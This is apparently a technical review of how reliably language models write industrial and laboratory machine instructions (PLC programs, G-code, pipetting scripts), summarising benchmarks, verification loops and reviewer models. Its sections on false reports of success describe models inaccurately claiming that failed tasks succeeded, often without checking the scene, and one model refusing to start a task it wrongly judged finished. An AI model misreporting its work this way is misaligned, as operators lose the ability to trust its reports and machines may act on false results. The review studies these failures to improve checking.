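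One solution is for the model to write the checks into a program that runs without it. Bai and colleagues compared three arrangements using Claude Opus 5.5, with 90 simulated trials of each:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model chooses one action at a time | 57.8% |
| The model sends several actions, with no checks in between | 65.6% |
| The model writes a program that can check the scene and react | 75.6% |

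Choosing one action at a time gives the model the most opportunities to react to feedback, but it also requires the most decisions, each of which can be wrong. In these trials, the harm from the extra decisions seems to have outweighed the benefit of the extra feedback.

The result did not carry over to a real robot. Bai and colleagues ran five tasks both in simulation and on a real robot. Claude's success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 36% on the robot when it wrote programs, and from 67% to 42% when it gave one action at a time. Real grasps slip and distances measured by camera can be wrong, so a program needs more checks than it does in simulation. One of Claude's programs placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and Claude then wrongly declared the task complete.

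### False reports of success

Models often report that a task has succeeded when it has failed. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Language to Action* with a simulated household robot. The robot first put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then had to swap the mug and the cube. It could carry only one object at a time, so it needed a temporary place for the other. The model then reported success or failure, and the researchers compared its report with the objects' positions in the simulator.

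The published success rates for the swap correspond to these numbers of trials:

| Model | Trials | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 231 | 75 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 212 | 108 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 36 | 45 |

DeepSeek reported success every time, correctly in 231 cases and falsely in 75, so an operator would learn nothing from its reports. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success. Sometimes a model refused to start because it classified the task as already finished.

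These models date from 2025, and the researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen in compressed versions, which may have made them worse. But the simulation was unusually easy. The software attached an object to the arm whenever the arm came close enough. It also took the objects' positions directly from the simulator and gave the model feedback on whether each action had worked, so noisy sensors can't explain the false reports.

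False reports can also affect later tasks. The robot saved each report in a searchable memory, labelled with the model's own judgement of whether the task had succeeded, so a failed swap could later turn up as an example of success. Qwen's success rate at swapping fell slightly as memories accumulated, and Shaji and colleagues suspect wrong labels were the reason. However, memory had no clear effect overall.

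Newer models do better in some tests. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, had models write programs for a simulated two-armed robot and compared their final claims with the outcomes. GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Claude Opus 5 ran both in the researchers' own software and in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each combination made 75 attempts:

| Outcome and claim | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5, researchers' software | Opus 5, Claude Code |
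|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeded, no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, claimed failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

An operator mostly needs to know how far to trust a model's claim of success. By these counts, GPT-6 Astra's claims were right 95% of the time (54 of 57), and Claude Opus 5's were right 73% of the time with either software. The attempts that ended without a claim had reached a limit on time or number of commands.

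Bai and colleagues found much higher rates of false claims. In their simulated tasks, 71% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts and 82% of Claude Opus 5.5's ended with a claim that the task was complete. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 15%. The tasks were different, and Lyu and colleagues' software has a separate field for success or failure in the final command, which may encourage a more careful judgement. A rate from one test is weak evidence of how often the same model will make false claims in a factory.

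Many of these failures were visible in the last images the model received. Bai and colleagues gave a judge model only those images from the attempt, and it recognised the failure in 70% of Claude's false claims of success and 81% of GPT-6 Astra's. The judge for GPT-6 Astra was the same model in a new conversation, so GPT-6 Astra had the evidence and the ability to recognise those failures during the original run. In 92% of its false claims, it had not looked at the scene again before declaring success. Asking for a fresh judgement of the final images therefore seems well worth the small extra effort, although it would still miss some failures.

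A model can also make the opposite error by failing to report that it has finished a task. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 simulated trials but failed to report it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving instead. With a real machine, unnecessary movements could undo finished work.

### Diagnosing and repairing a failure

Once the software has detected a failure, it can try to correct it. The simplest response is to repeat the action. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, in 60 trials per version. Converted to numbers of trials, the results were:

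| Version | Successes | Failures | Failures with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 44 | 16 | 14 |
| Failed actions reported to the model | 44 | 16 | 13 |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 40 | 20 | 15 |

Only two of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp. With retries, the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15 because more trials failed, although the share of failures that ended in a false claim fell from 88% to 75%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Checking individual actions also can't detect a wrong plan when every action in it succeeds.

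Feedback is more useful if it changes what the model tries next. In a household task from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, a DeepSeek model washed some soap and put it in an object called `Bathtub`, which met only one of the three goal conditions. Repeating that placement more carefully would not have helped. Gemini 3.8 initially did the same, but then moved the soap to `BathtubBasin`, which met all three conditions.

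An ontology can help here by recording exactly which condition is unmet. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, describe a system that works like this:

1. Software lists the facts that the task requires, such as `in_region(plate, stove_front)`.
2. It compares them with facts from the simulator or from a model's prediction of what will happen.
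3. If a required fact is missing, it records the relation and the objects involved, and assigns a type of repair.
4. After a repair, it checks the task's success condition again and accepts the result only if the condition holds.

In the gripper cell, the required fact after step 3 might be `holds(gripper_1, workpiece_1)`. If `PartHeld` stays FALSE, the software would record this fact as missing and could assign a repair that opens the jaws, repositions the lift and tries again. This is more useful to an engineer than a message that the task failed or a score showing that the scene looks 90% right.

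Wang and colleagues tested repairs on ten kinds of simulated task. They replayed 2,000 short sections of recorded demonstrations, of which 1,739 succeeded. The system repaired 142 of the 261 failures, or 54%, which raised the overall success rate from 87% to 94%.

This result is much weaker evidence for robots than it appears. The repair changed the positions of objects or joints directly in the simulator, so no robot arm had to make the movement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not test a real robot. The demonstrations used for evaluation also overlapped with those used to prepare the repair model's training data.

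The ontology's contribution is unknown too. A single trained network proposed every repair, so the diagnosis did not choose between different methods, and the study did not test the network without the ontology. The tasks came as formal specifications, so the system did not have to interpret an operator's words. In one separate example, a simulated arm placed a mug wrongly, failed the check and succeeded on the second attempt. This is closer to what a factory would need, but one selected example does not provide a success rate.

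### What feedback cannot fix

Feedback comes too late to correct an irreversible action. If a laboratory robot adds the wrong reagent, a sensor may detect the change in colour, but the sample is already ruined. Kim and colleagues' scoring reflects this by counting a safety violation even if the plant later recovers. For such actions, the program has to check the preconditions before it gives the command. In the gripper cell, it should open the jaws over a bin only if `AtBinA` and `LiftIsDown` are both TRUE.

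Feedback can also be wrong. In Bai and colleagues' real-robot setup, two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by up to 1.5 centimetres, which could easily make a gripper miss a small part. Their automatic checks matched human judgements for 97% of grasps but only 80% of placements. A model that acted on every check would sometimes redo a good placement or leave a bad one uncorrected.

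Even the corrected gripper program will lift empty jaws without reporting a fault if `PartHeld` is stuck at TRUE. An engineer can catch this defect by adding a rule that `PartHeld` and `GripperOpen` must never both be TRUE. The rule would not help if the jaws closed on packaging and the sensor registered it as a workpiece.

Finally, a sensor may work perfectly while the model misinterprets what it measures. The Agents4PLC program that waited for a receiver's confirmation before releasing the workpiece treated a signal meaning "received" as if it meant "ready". The verification software did not detect the problem because it had no model of the plant and allowed the signal to become TRUE at any time. When Kim and colleagues ran the program in their simulated plant under three conditions for 1,600 scans each, the gripper stayed closed throughout.

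## Checking an instruction before it runs

Since feedback comes too late for some errors, software and people can also look for them before the machine starts. The usual checks differ a good deal in what a pass means:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The program obeys the language's grammar and type rules | Whether it does the right thing |
| Manufacturer's simulator | The commands run to the end on a virtual machine | Whether the result is what the user wanted |
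| Proof of stated properties | No sequence of inputs makes the program break them | Properties that nobody stated, or that somebody stated wrongly |
| Rules written by experts | The program avoids the mistakes on the experts' list | Mistakes not on the list |
| Review by a second model | Another model found no error | Errors that it overlooked |

Most of the systems below combine several checks and return any errors to the language model for another try.

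### Compilation

Older models often failed even the basic check of whether their code compiles. In tests for *AutoPLC* (2024), a system that writes Structured Text for particular manufacturers' controllers, Claude 3.5 on its own wrote code that compiled 58% of the time in the programming environment CODESYS and 27% of the time in Siemens' TIA Portal, which uses a different dialect. AutoPLC, which has a knowledge base for each manufacturer, wrote code that compiled more than 90% of the time.

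Many programs that compile still fail when they run. Kim and colleagues ran compiled programs from two systems in simulated plants, and 44% of the runs for one system and 40% for the other ended with an unfinished task, a safety violation or both.

A compiler can also reject a working program. MATIEC, an open-source compiler, rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs in the same benchmark, although all of them worked in the simulated plants. It rejected them because of how they converted or mixed number types, and all 31 compiled after small rewrites. A language model that receives such an error message may use up its remaining attempts fixing harmless notation.

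### Proving that a program has a property

A *model checker* is software that examines every state a program can reach, for every possible sequence of inputs, and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. (The "model" here is a mathematical description of the program, not a language model.) For the gripper cell, an engineer might require that the program never goes from step 3 to step 4 unless the gripper holds a workpiece. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this becomes:

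```
G ( (Step = 3 AND X (Step = 4)) → X PartHeld )
```

`G` means "at every scan" and `X` means "at the next scan". If `Step` is 3 after one scan and 4 after the next, the program must have read `PartHeld` as TRUE in that second scan.

The corrected gripper program has this property because only `PartHeld` can take it from step 3 to step 4. The fixed-wait program lacks it, and a model checker would find a sequence in which `PartHeld` stays FALSE, the 400-millisecond timer runs out after 40 scans, and `Step` becomes 4 anyway. This sequence, called a *counterexample*, shows the language model exactly how its program goes wrong.

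LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, two systems from 2024, use these results in a loop:

1. The language model writes a program from the request.
2. A compiler tries to build it. If that fails, the model receives the error messages and revises the program.
3. A model checker tests the properties. If one fails, the model receives the result and revises again.
4. The loop ends when the properties hold or the attempts run out.

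In LLM4PLC, a person guides the process. The review *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%, although part of that gain may come from better prompts and extra training of the model. Agents4PLC runs without a person and uses separate agents for syntax checking and verification. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports that Agents4PLC with GPT-4o produced verifiable programs for 68% of 16 easy tasks (roughly 11) and 42.3% of seven medium ones (roughly three). AutoPLC later reached 78% on the same 23 tasks. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the test was small.

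The property above has an obvious gap, which is that a program that never leaves step 3 also satisfies it. The engineer could add a second property, that some sequence of inputs leads to step 8:

```
EF (Step = 8)
```

Even model checking can miss a deadlock. The earlier faulty program waits for `GripperOpen` before it commands the jaws to open, so on the real cell it never reaches step 8. But a model checker with no description of the gripper lets every sensor change at any time, so it can set `GripperOpen` to TRUE and find a route to step 8. Requiring that the program *always* reaches step 8 would make the correct program fail too, because the checker could keep `PartHeld` FALSE forever. The checker needs a model of the plant to tell the two programs apart.

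Proofs also often fail to finish. Kim and colleagues adapted both systems to GPT-5.5 and ran them on the 100 tasks in their benchmark:

| Result of the verification | LLM4PLC | Agents4PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 1 | 11 |
| Attempts ran out with a property violated or not usefully tested | 12 | 20 |
| Time ran out | 63 | 69 |
| Tool crashed or reported an error | 23 | 0 |
| Program never passed the syntax check | 1 | 0 |

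Checks run out of time because the number of states grows quickly. Each additional on-off sensor doubles the number of input combinations, and the hardest group of tasks averaged 128 inputs and outputs. Raising the limit from 120 to 300 seconds barely helped, and only two of LLM4PLC's 63 unfinished checks finished. Another 15 found a violated property before time ran out, but the adapted system did not pass such partial results to the language model.

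A further weakness is that, in this version of LLM4PLC, the model checker examined a separate description of the planned logic, written by the language model, rather than the final program. The program could still differ from the plan.

### G-code: comparing paths and proving clearance

GLLM, the G-code generator by Abdelaal and colleagues, has no model checker. Its checks are simpler:

- Every command must be on a list of known commands. This catches `G022`, a slip for `G02`.
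- Nothing may follow `M30`, which ends the program.
- The tool may not make a rapid move while it is cutting.
- In drilling, the tool may not move sideways below a safe height.
- The path must match the one that the user has confirmed, within a tolerance.

The last check uses the *Hausdorff distance* between the two paths. For each point on either path, the software measures the distance to the nearest point on the other, and the largest of these is the Hausdorff distance. If the program puts one corner of a square 3 millimetres too far out, the result is about 3 millimetres, and the model receives that number with the error message.

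But GLLM compares only the X and Y coordinates. If the user wants a pocket 2 millimetres deep and the program cuts 20 millimetres deep, the distance is zero. The measure also ignores the order in which the tool visits the points.

Abdelaal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on six shapes, with five runs each. When the software first sorted the request into a structured list of parameters, most combinations of model and task succeeded every time. However, a run counted as a success if it passed GLLM's own checks, which had already guided the corrections, so the result does not show that the parts would have been made correctly.

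None of these checks takes account of the clamps. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes to combine GLLM with a proof that the tool will not hit them. Software first reads the shapes of the workpiece and clamps from a 3D design file and puts their positions in the prompt. After the language model has written the G-code, a parser divides the workspace into small cubes and works out which ones the tool will pass through. A prover then checks each move:

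```
footprint = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin
rapid move (G0):    footprint ∩ (fixtures ∪ stock) = ∅
cutting move (G1):  footprint ∩ fixtures = ∅
```

The symbol ⊕ adds every point of one shape to every point of another, so the first line thickens the path by the size of the tool and then by a safety margin. "Stock" is the uncut material, and ∅ means the two sets have no cube in common. The method borrows from *separation logic*, which is used to prove that different parts of a program use different areas of memory, but it uses cubes instead of memory addresses.

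Suppose the cutter has a radius of 5 millimetres, the margin is 2 millimetres, and the cutter's centre passes 6 millimetres from a clamp. The cutter would clear the clamp by 1 millimetre, but the proof fails because the footprint, which includes the margin, extends 7 millimetres from the centre. The language model then receives the line number, the bounds of the overlap and advice such as raising the tool before moving sideways. The loop repeats until every move passes.

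The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The design file matches the machine. The right clamps are in the right places, the stock has the stated size, and the right tool is in the spindle.
- The clamps and workpiece do not move.
- The margin covers every deviation from the programmed path, including lag in the motors and bending of the tool. If the tool in the example strayed by 4 millimetres, it could hit a clamp that the proof had cleared.
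- The parser interprets each command as the machine's controller does.

Lee's claim that the method guarantees safety without human validation is too strong, because somebody still has to confirm that the clamps are where the file puts them. The claim that the feedback has no false positives is also doubtful, since the 6-millimetre path above would probably have been safe. Lee has not yet published experiments showing how often a language model arrives at a provable program. The published code for reading design files gives positions for cylinders and spheres but only a label for flat surfaces, so handling a flat-sided clamp would need more work.

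The two methods would complement each other well. GLLM's path comparison rejects a program that cuts a circle instead of a square, even if the program avoids the clamps and so passes Lee's proof. Lee's proof rejects a program that follows the right outline but runs through a clamp, which the path comparison accepts. A program that cuts the 20-millimetre pocket could pass both checks.

### Laboratory scripts that run and ruin the experiment

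PCR copies DNA so that a laboratory can detect it. A run normally includes a *no-template control*, a well with no sample DNA, which should stay negative. If a script uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, the tip may carry DNA into the control. The Opentrons simulator accepts the script because every command is valid. But the control may turn positive, and then the laboratory can't trust the results from the other wells.

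AEGIS, by Setty and colleagues, looks for mistakes like this before the run. Its 22 rules cover matters such as fresh tips, the order of dilutions and missing ingredients. A language model receives the script, the rules and an explanation of the Opentrons commands, and checks the script against each rule.

The test set had 24 scripts, 13 of them with a planted error. The other 11 were supposed to be correct, but two of these, from Opentrons' own tutorials, turned out to reuse tips wrongly. That makes 15 faulty scripts and nine good ones. The published scores imply these results:

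| Check | Faulty scripts found, of 15 | Good scripts wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as fixed text patterns, no language model | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o without the rules | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 without the rules | 15 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 with the rules | 15 | 1 |

Without the rules, GPT-4o found every error but also flagged nearly every good script, so its warnings barely distinguished bad scripts from good ones. Text patterns alone missed errors that depend on how the code runs, such as a loop that reuses a tip because of a default setting. The combination worked best. With the rules, Nemotron-3 Ultra, a free open-weight model, did as well as Claude Opus 4.

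Each planted error broke exactly one of the 22 rules. Setty and colleagues therefore describe the test as one of rule coverage. It does not measure how often AEGIS would catch a mistake that no rule covers.

Even a correct script can fail if the pipette draws air, so AEGIS also monitors the robot with a camera during the run. In recorded trials, its image-based detector caught 23 of 36 planted failures but raised a false alarm on six of ten normal wells. The full system therefore stops the robot only if a vision-language model confirms the alarm.

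When several robots work together, the movements between them need checking too. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty et al., 2026) puts a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the laboratory, between the language model and the machines. The simulation detects collisions, missing plates and positions beyond a robot's reach, and returns a description of each error to the model.

Six models wrote instructions for a PCR experiment. On the first try, five left out the steps to open the thermocycler (which heats and cools the samples) and the plate reader before the robot arm inserted a plate. GPT-5 made no mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both omissions after one error message, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the omission named in the message and needed a third simulation run.

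Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed after three runs, but its instructions left out the step of removing the seal from the plate before the reader measured it. The simulation includes no liquids, chemistry or biology, so leaving the seal on did not make it fail. A researcher noticed the missing step. Hsu and colleagues require a person to review every protocol for this reason. In their laboratory, they also ran a PCR protocol from the system. The test wells showed amplified DNA, the controls did not, and the readings were consistent with those from a scientist working by hand.

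### When the program and its properties share a mistake

A language model that writes both a program and the properties the program must satisfy can make the same mistake in both. This is how the Agents4PLC program passed verification in Kim and colleagues' tests, even though it waited for a receiver's confirmation before releasing the workpiece.

The task description defines the input `X22` as that confirmation. The system took it to mean that the receiver was ready, and wrote properties with the same meaning. One of them amounts to this:

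```
G ( (OpenGripper AND NOT TaskComplete) → X22 )
```

Under this rule, the program must never open the gripper before the task is complete unless `X22` is TRUE. The program obeys the rule, but on the plant `X22` confirms receipt and becomes TRUE only after the release, so the gripper never opens. The proof was valid, but it showed only that the program matched a misreading of the task.

A good program can also fail a check because the property being checked is wrong. The 11 Agents4PLC programs with proved properties succeeded in 37 of 40 runs on the simulated plants. The three failures appear to be the `X22` program under its three test conditions. The 14 programs that still violated a property when the attempts ran out succeeded at about the same rate, in 49 of 53 runs. The two groups had different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but some of the violated properties were probably wrong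 or too strict.

As a precaution, an engineer who has a program that already works on a similar machine can test the properties on it first. A working release program opens the gripper while `X22` is still FALSE, so it would have immediately violated the property above and exposed the misreading.

### Do independent specifications and reviewers help?

Having somebody else write the properties would probably have helped in the `X22` case, because the task description was clear and a second reader would be unlikely to misread it in the same way. That reader would also have to describe how the receiver behaves, because a correct property such as "the program can reach the release" still passes if the model checker may switch `X22` on at any time. Kim and colleagues found the deadlock because their simulated plant, which they had built separately from the program, turned `X22` on only after a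 transfer. If the language model had also written the plant description, it could have repeated the misreading there.

Independent specifications also contain errors. Four practitioners reviewed the 100 task descriptions in Kim and colleagues' benchmark before its release, and 18 needed revision. Similarly, a laboratory might well have used the two faulty Opentrons tutorials as examples of correct scripts. If a manual is wrong, two careful readers will both repeat its error. Independence makes shared mistakes less likely, but it works best when the second source is the machine itself or someone who knows it.

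A cheaper option is to have a second language model review the instructions. Choi and colleagues tested a system that does this on 30 protocols for ELISA, a laboratory test that uses antibodies to measure substances such as proteins. One model turns the written protocol into structured steps, and rule-based software expands these into machine commands, turning four washes into 34 commands. A second model then checks the result against the original text for missing steps, wrong values and wrong order. If it finds a problem, the first model tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

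They tried seven models as translators and three as reviewers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, the share of correct parameters and commands, less a penalty for invented ones, changed like this:

| Translator | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | about 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | about 40% | 70–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 35–40% |
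| GPT-4.1-nano | 7% | about 13% |

Using GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the reviewer barely improved any translator's results, because both approved too much. GPT-5 was the best of the seven translators but a poor reviewer, even of other companies' models. Choi and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's critical ability matters more than its being a different model from the translator, and their results support this.

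They also argue that models are biased towards their own work, but the experiment provides little evidence for that. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick were no better at reviewing other models than at reviewing themselves, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reviewed its own translations.

Even the good reviewer eventually approved about 40% of GPT-4.1-nano's protocols, although the average accuracy across all the model's protocols was only about 13%. Most of the approved protocols almost certainly contained errors, because the average would have been at least 40% if they had all been correct. The model that writes the first translation matters more than the reviewer here, since GPT-5 without review did far better than a weak model with three attempts.

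A model reviewing its own work can miss errors because it lacks evidence. With the simulation turned off, Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that put two plates in the plate reader at once and asked it to review its instructions. It found the conflict and revised the plan to move the first plate to a transfer station. In a second review, it found that this plate now blocked the station and moved it elsewhere. It then declared the protocol ready, but the robot arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices, and some plates were turned the wrong way for the next robot. The digital twin can detect both problems.

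A reviewer can be more useful if it has information that the program's author lacked. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, gave GPT-4.1 a G-code program and a screenshot of the lathe's control panel. Three lights on the panel show whether the machine has clamped the workpiece and whether its X and Z axes have reached their reference positions. The prompt included rules for these lights, such as that the spindle may not start unless the clamp light is on. The model could then flag a valid program because the workpiece was not clamped.

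Adding seven worked examples to the prompt improved error detection overall, but the test had only 16 pairs of programs and screenshots, too few to show how often the model would miss an open clamp. If the lathe can report the three states directly, a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rules without interpreting a screenshot.

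## How many errors remain in recent evaluations

The *residual error rate* is the share of instructions that are still wrong after the stated grounding and checks. Two benchmarks from October 2026 measure it fairly directly for PLC programs. CycleBench compares each generated program with a correct one, scan by scan, and PLCWorld connects the program to a simulated machine. Results for robots are more scattered, but they cover newer models and include trials on real hardware.

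### CycleBench

To build CycleBench, Chen and colleagues collected 301 working pieces of Structured Text, mostly from GitHub and the datasets of earlier systems. For each one, they wrote a description of its behaviour and a list of its inputs and outputs. A model has to write the program from these. Software then runs the new program beside the original, with the same inputs and the same clock, and compares every output after every scan. One wrong value in any scan counts as a failure. The tasks are small, and the median one has two inputs, two outputs, 29 lines of code and a test that lasts 15 scans.

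Eight models wrote programs directly and with adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC that kept the compiler feedback but left out the formal proofs. Of the 9,632 resulting programs, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed when run.

Longer programs did much worse. These are the results for programs that the models wrote directly, grouped by the length of the original:

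| Length of the original | Compiled | Correct | Wrong among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 lines | 90.8% | 87.2% | 4% |
| 21–40 lines | 88.6% | 80.4% | 9% |
| 41–80 lines | 72.9% | 54.6% | 25% |
| Over 80 lines | 72.7% | 48.6% | 33% |

From 41 lines upwards, the share that compiles hardly changes, but the share that works keeps falling. A compiler's approval is therefore worth least for the programs that are hardest to check by eye. The full eight-step program for the gripper cell would probably fall in the third group, and programs for real production lines are usually far longer than any of these. (Only 27 of the tasks are in the longest group, so its figures are the least certain.)

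Few of these errors were invented names. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures among 1,505 programs that five of the models wrote directly. An invalid variable reference was the first compiler error in only 21 programs. Another 157 programs ran but behaved wrongly. The most common faults in those were wrongly updated outputs (43), mistakes in arithmetic or limits (35), and timing errors (25), such as calling a timer too early in the scan. The models were given the list of signals, which probably explains why they rarely made one up.

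### Errors that come and go between checks

The shift register described earlier is wrong only at scans 12 and 13, so a tester who checked only scans 10 and 15 would miss the fault. In another program, a motion-activated light came on one scan late because the program called the timer before passing it the new sensor reading.

Chen and colleagues measured how many of the 157 failures a less thorough test would have missed:

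| Scans checked | Failures missed | Programs that appear correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.5% |
| Every second scan | 11 | 80.3% |
| Every fifth scan | 34 | 81.8% |
| Every tenth scan | 47 | 82.7% |
| Only the last scan | 98 | 86.1% |

The three middle rows include the first and last scan of every test. A check at every fifth scan misses between 19 and 44 failures, depending on which scan it starts from.

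This standard is stricter than some machines need. A light that came on one scan late would not matter, and three of the 157 failures were only rounding differences. But the tests are short, and a program that matches the original for 15 scans may still fail on untested inputs. Many of the tasks come from public code that the models may have seen in training, which would inflate the results.

### CycleGen

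Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors with a method called CycleGen:

1. The model reads the task and writes up to six short tests, with the outputs it expects at each scan.
2. In a separate conversation, without seeing the tests, the same model writes five programs.
3. If a program does not compile, the model gets the error messages and one chance to repair it.
4. Software runs the remaining programs on the tests and picks the one that does best.

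| Model | Correct, written directly | Correct with CycleGen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| Average | 74.6% | 83.3% |

The weaker models gained most, and GPT-5.5 gained only about two points. More than half of the average gain came from having five programs to choose from. Taking the first one that passed a basic compiler check raised the average to 79.9%, and the repairs and tests added the other 3.4 points. CycleGen used about nine times as many tokens as a single attempt. Generating eight programs instead of five did not improve the results further.

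The models' tests were often wrong. In a sample of 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran these tests on the original, correct programs, which passed only 75 of the 138 sets of tests that ran reliably. A faulty test can still help to rank the five programs, because all five run against the same test, but it can't show that the highest-ranked program is correct. The same model writes the tests and the programs, so it may make the same mistake about the task in both, as happened with the `X22` signal. Even with CycleGen, 12% of the programs that compiled were wrong. The figure may be higher for new tasks, because Chen and colleagues developed the method on this benchmark.

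### PLCWorld

CycleBench includes no machine, so a program can match the original's outputs without showing whether a workpiece reached its bin. Kim and colleagues test this in PLCWorld, where a simulated plant responds to the program's outputs and sends back sensor readings.

One of its simplest tasks is similar to step 3 in the gripper cell. The program must pick up a product when a start signal arrives. The jaws take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to close, and a sensor reports when they hold the product. Each scan takes 10 milliseconds. The program must finish within 1,550 scans and then keep holding the product until the test ends, at least 50 scans later. Starting before the signal is a safety violation.

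Half of the 100 tasks are about moving equipment and half are about handling material. Each program runs under several conditions, such as faster or slower jaws, for a total of 473 combinations of task and condition. Kim and colleagues define difficulty by what the program has to coordinate. In the gripper cell, closing the jaws would be easy, the eight-step sequence would be medium, and sharing one gripper between two conveyors with separate jobs would be hard.

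Each model wrote three programs per task, so each had 3 × 473 = 1,419 cases. GPT-5.5's programs for 26 of these failed a basic check of their syntax and signal declarations and never ran. The other 1,393 cases ended like this:

| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

The benchmark's three measures follow from these counts:

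```
success rate   = (873 + 16) / 1,419       = 62.6%
violation rate = (16 + 215) / 1,393       = 16.6%
execution gap  = (16 + 289 + 215) / 1,393 = 37.3%
```

The success rate counts programs that never ran as failures, while the violation rate leaves them out. The *execution gap* is the share of accepted cases in which the task failed, the program broke a safety rule, or both happened.

### From one job to two

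GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.0% of the easy cases and 84.1% of the medium ones, but in only 24.5% of the hard ones. Its results for the two kinds of task were:

| Difficulty | Moving equipment: success | Moving equipment: violations | Handling material: success | Handling material: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

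The programs seem to fail at coordinating separate jobs, but the hard tasks are also bigger. The hard tasks about moving equipment average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with about nine for the easy tasks. Kim and colleagues warn that the results don't separate the effect of coordination from that of size.

Across all the models and methods, 2,429 of the failed cases missed the deadline for finishing the task. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for the whole task but left the deadlines for individual steps unchanged, only 45 of these succeeded, so most were not just slow. Many programs were probably waiting for something that would never happen, like the earlier program that waited for the jaws to open before commanding them to open.

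GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 2.2% of its PLCWorld cases. Most of its programs failed the basic check, and only 219 cases ran. In the easy tasks about moving equipment, it succeeded in 8% of cases and committed no safety violations, so a low violation rate can simply mean that little happened. The same model got 73% of its programs right on CycleBench, probably because most of those programs are small building blocks, while a PLCWorld program has to run a whole machine, with 38 signals on average.

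Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model than GPT-5.5, had about the same success rate (61.2%) and a smaller execution gap (30.7%). But only 82% of its cases passed the basic check, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5, so its gap may be smaller because the check rejected its worst programs early.

### Four checking workflows, no consistent gain

Kim and colleagues also paired GPT-5.5 with four systems that generate and check programs. Three were adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. The fourth, SemaPLC, gives the model tools to compile, test and revise its program. The last column gives the median tokens per task from a separate run on 18 tasks.

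| Method | Success rate | Execution gap | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.1% | 39.2% | 12,000 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 40.7% | 31,000 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 44.3% | 48,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 45.5% | 524,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 48.8% | 73,000 |

Chance could explain every difference between GPT-5.5's success rate and the others. The row for GPT-5.5 alone shows one of its three runs, and the other two did slightly better, at 63.4%.

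The checks brought no improvement partly because they seldom changed a program. In the 18-task run, LLM4PLC revised five programs and AutoPLC two. Another reason is that a compiler can't detect a program that waits forever, and a proof without a model of the plant can miss this error too. CycleBench also found little or no benefit. The adapted Agents4PLC raised the average share of correct programs by less than two points, LLM4PLC made no difference, and AutoPLC lowered the share by 12 points. Both research groups had to rebuild or omit parts of these systems, so the originals might do better.

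For the direct results, the models wrote each program in one attempt, with no tools and no chance to see it run. The 62.6% is therefore a success rate for first drafts, which an engineer would try in a simulator and ask the model to correct. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), which tests plans for household robots, feedback from a simulated scene raised GPT-5's success rate from 24% to 88%. The rate for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose only from zero to 12%, so the model has to be good enough to use the feedback.

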